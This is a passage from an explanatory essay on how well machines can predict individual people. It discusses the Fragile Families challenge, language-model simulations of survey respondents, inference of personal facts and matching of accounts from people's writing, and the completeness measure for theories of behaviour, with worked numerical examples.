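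Charles normally did well at his online school, but in the term the study measured, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. He got 1.75 on the study's scale of 1 to 4, and the model had predicted 3.15. Another child, Bella, lost her father, and her mother became depressed. The model's data ended when the children were nine, before any of this happened.

Other facts were available but were missing from the records or recorded too roughly. Lola got 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents had given her an address that let her attend a better school. Hennessey got 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71. At nine she had said that she and her mother were "not very close", the lowest answer on the form, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

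Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Collecting more facts about each child would reduce the irreducible error, but it could increase the learning error because there would be more to learn from the same number of children. Even if an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that allowed each pair to interact would have 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from.

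The interviews can't show how much of the error each cause explains, because a reason for a bad grade is easy to find afterwards, and other children who lost a parent may have kept their grades up. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over short periods, such as a day, or when someone's past behaviour is a good guide to the future, and Maria's next order meets both conditions.

### Simulating particular people

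Survey answers are also easier to predict than the next six years of a child's life. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. The models matched people's real answers on 69% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported a score of 85%. Models that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71%.

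This way of scoring makes the simulations look closer to the best possible result than they are. Suppose Maria has a 90% chance of answering yes each time she is asked a particular question. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but a machine that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. So a person's agreement with herself is not an upper limit on how well a machine can predict her.

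Later tests used more people and more varied questions. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions, some of which they asked again later. Simulations matched people's answers about 72% of the time, while people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. A larger project, by Tianyi Peng, Toubia and others, compared people with their simulations in 19 new studies. Accuracy was about 75%, but simulations given only a person's demographic details were just as accurate. Across people, the correlation between the simulated answers and the real ones was only about 0.2.

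Both results can be true because high accuracy may require very little knowledge of individuals. Suppose half of all people choose 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, a quarter choose 2 and a quarter choose 4. A machine that predicts 3 for everyone is wrong by half a point on average, which is an eighth of the scale, so by one common measure it is 87.5% accurate. But its predictions don't reflect any of the differences between people. Correlation measures how well predictions track those differences, and in the 19 studies it improved when the simulations had detailed information about each person.

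A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. No prediction could reach a correlation of 1, because people's answers also vary from day to day. If people's answers to a question correlate at 0.6 with their own later answers, the predictions of a machine that knew their lasting opinions exactly would correlate with their answers at about √0.6, or 0.77. The simulations probably fell well short of what was possible.

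### What people's writing gives away

Machines do much better at inferring personal facts about someone. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as where they lived, what they earned and their sex. Its first guess was right up to 85% of the time. But human readers supplied the correct answers, so the test covered only facts that people could also work out from the comments.

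In 2026, Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match accounts that belonged to the same person, such as an account on the forum Hacker News and a LinkedIn profile. In their best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that precision.

Counting bits makes these results less surprising. There are about 8 billion people, and log₂(8 billion) is about 33, so 33 bits of identifying information are enough to pick out one of them. Someone who mentions her town, her job and an unusual hobby may have revealed most of those bits. So a machine could recognise Maria's writing anywhere and still know very little about how her mind works.

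Personality is harder to infer. In a 2024 study, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people's personalities from their Facebook posts. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire answers, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Newer models may do better, but the questionnaire itself only records what people say about themselves.

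### How much was there to predict?

A low score could mean that the model is weak, that it lacks some important information, or that the behaviour is largely random. In 2022, Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan published a measure, called completeness, that helps to separate these possibilities. An earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), describes it as the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures. In simplified notation, the formula is

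completeness = (E_baseline − E_model) / (E_baseline − E_best),

where E_baseline is the error of a simple guess, E_model is the model's error, and E_best is the lowest error anyone could achieve with the same information.

Suppose Maria orders tea with probability 0.9 when she has work the next day and 0.3 when she doesn't, and that she has work the next day on half her visits. A waiter who always predicts tea with probability 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. The lowest error anyone could achieve knowing only her work schedule is 0.15. A model that predicts tea with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 has an error of 0.16. Its completeness is (0.24 − 0.16)/(0.24 − 0.15) = 0.89, so there is little to gain from improving the model, even though its R² is only 0.33.

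Now suppose that knowing how Maria slept would lower the best possible error to 0.08. The same model is only 50% complete when measured against this larger set of information.

| Part of the model's error | Size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.01 | Better use of her work schedule |
| Missing information | 0.07 | Asking how she slept |
| Still irreducible | 0.08 | Some further kind of information, or nothing |

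Irreducible noise is variation that no model could predict from the inputs it has, so it falls from 0.15 to 0.08 when we also ask about her sleep. The remaining 0.08 might be pure chance or depend on something nobody has thought to ask about, and we can't tell which from completeness.

Theories of human behavior differ widely in how much of the predictable variation they capture. Fudenberg and his co-authors found that prospect theory, a standard theory of how people judge risks, captured about 95% of the predictable variation in how much people thought simple gambles were worth. A better theory of the same gambles could hardly improve on that, though more information about the people might. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) reports that existing theories captured only about 15% of the predictable variation when people tried to make up random sequences of coin flips,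 so the same information contained patterns that those theories had missed.

Researchers could estimate the best possible error for the coin flips because a person's first seven flips can come out in only 128 ways. With enough people, they could tabulate what tends to follow each sequence. No such table could exist for the Fragile Families records, which would have 2¹²,⁹⁴² possible combinations even if every variable had only two values. We therefore don't know how close the best predictions came to the best possible error. The 160 teams made similar predictions, but this is only weak evidence that they were near the limit, since they all had too few families to learn from.

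High completeness also doesn't show that a model works like a person. A model flexible enough to fit any pattern would fit real behaviour too, which was part of Orr and colleagues' complaint about Centaur. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends measuring a model's restrictiveness as well, meaning how badly it fits artificial data. A model that fits human data well and artificial data badly has captured something specific to people, but another model with a different mechanism could pass the same test.

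### What good inference needs

The quickest way to learn about one person is to start from what is known about others. Suppose the waiter thinks that what he knows about other customers should count as much as ten earlier orders from Maria, six of them for tea. If she then orders tea five times out of five, his estimate of the probability that she orders tea next time is (6 + 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.73. After 90 teas in 100 orders, it is 96/110 = 0.87, and what he knows about other customers hardly affects it. Starting from other people helps most when he knows little about her, but it will mislead him if she is unlike them.

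He also needs recent, relevant facts about her, such as how she slept. Asking the same question on different days would help him separate a lasting preference from a passing mood. He should write down his forecasts before she orders, because her choice is easy to explain afterwards.

With all this, a machine could become very good at predicting Maria's orders and what she would say about them. It still couldn't tell whether she strongly prefers a dish or just chooses consistently, and it would have no measurements of her neurons. Even a complete list of everything she remembers, at Landauer's figure of 10⁹ bits, would contain only about two millionths of the information that her synapse strengths might hold, and it wouldn't show where in her brain any of those memories are.
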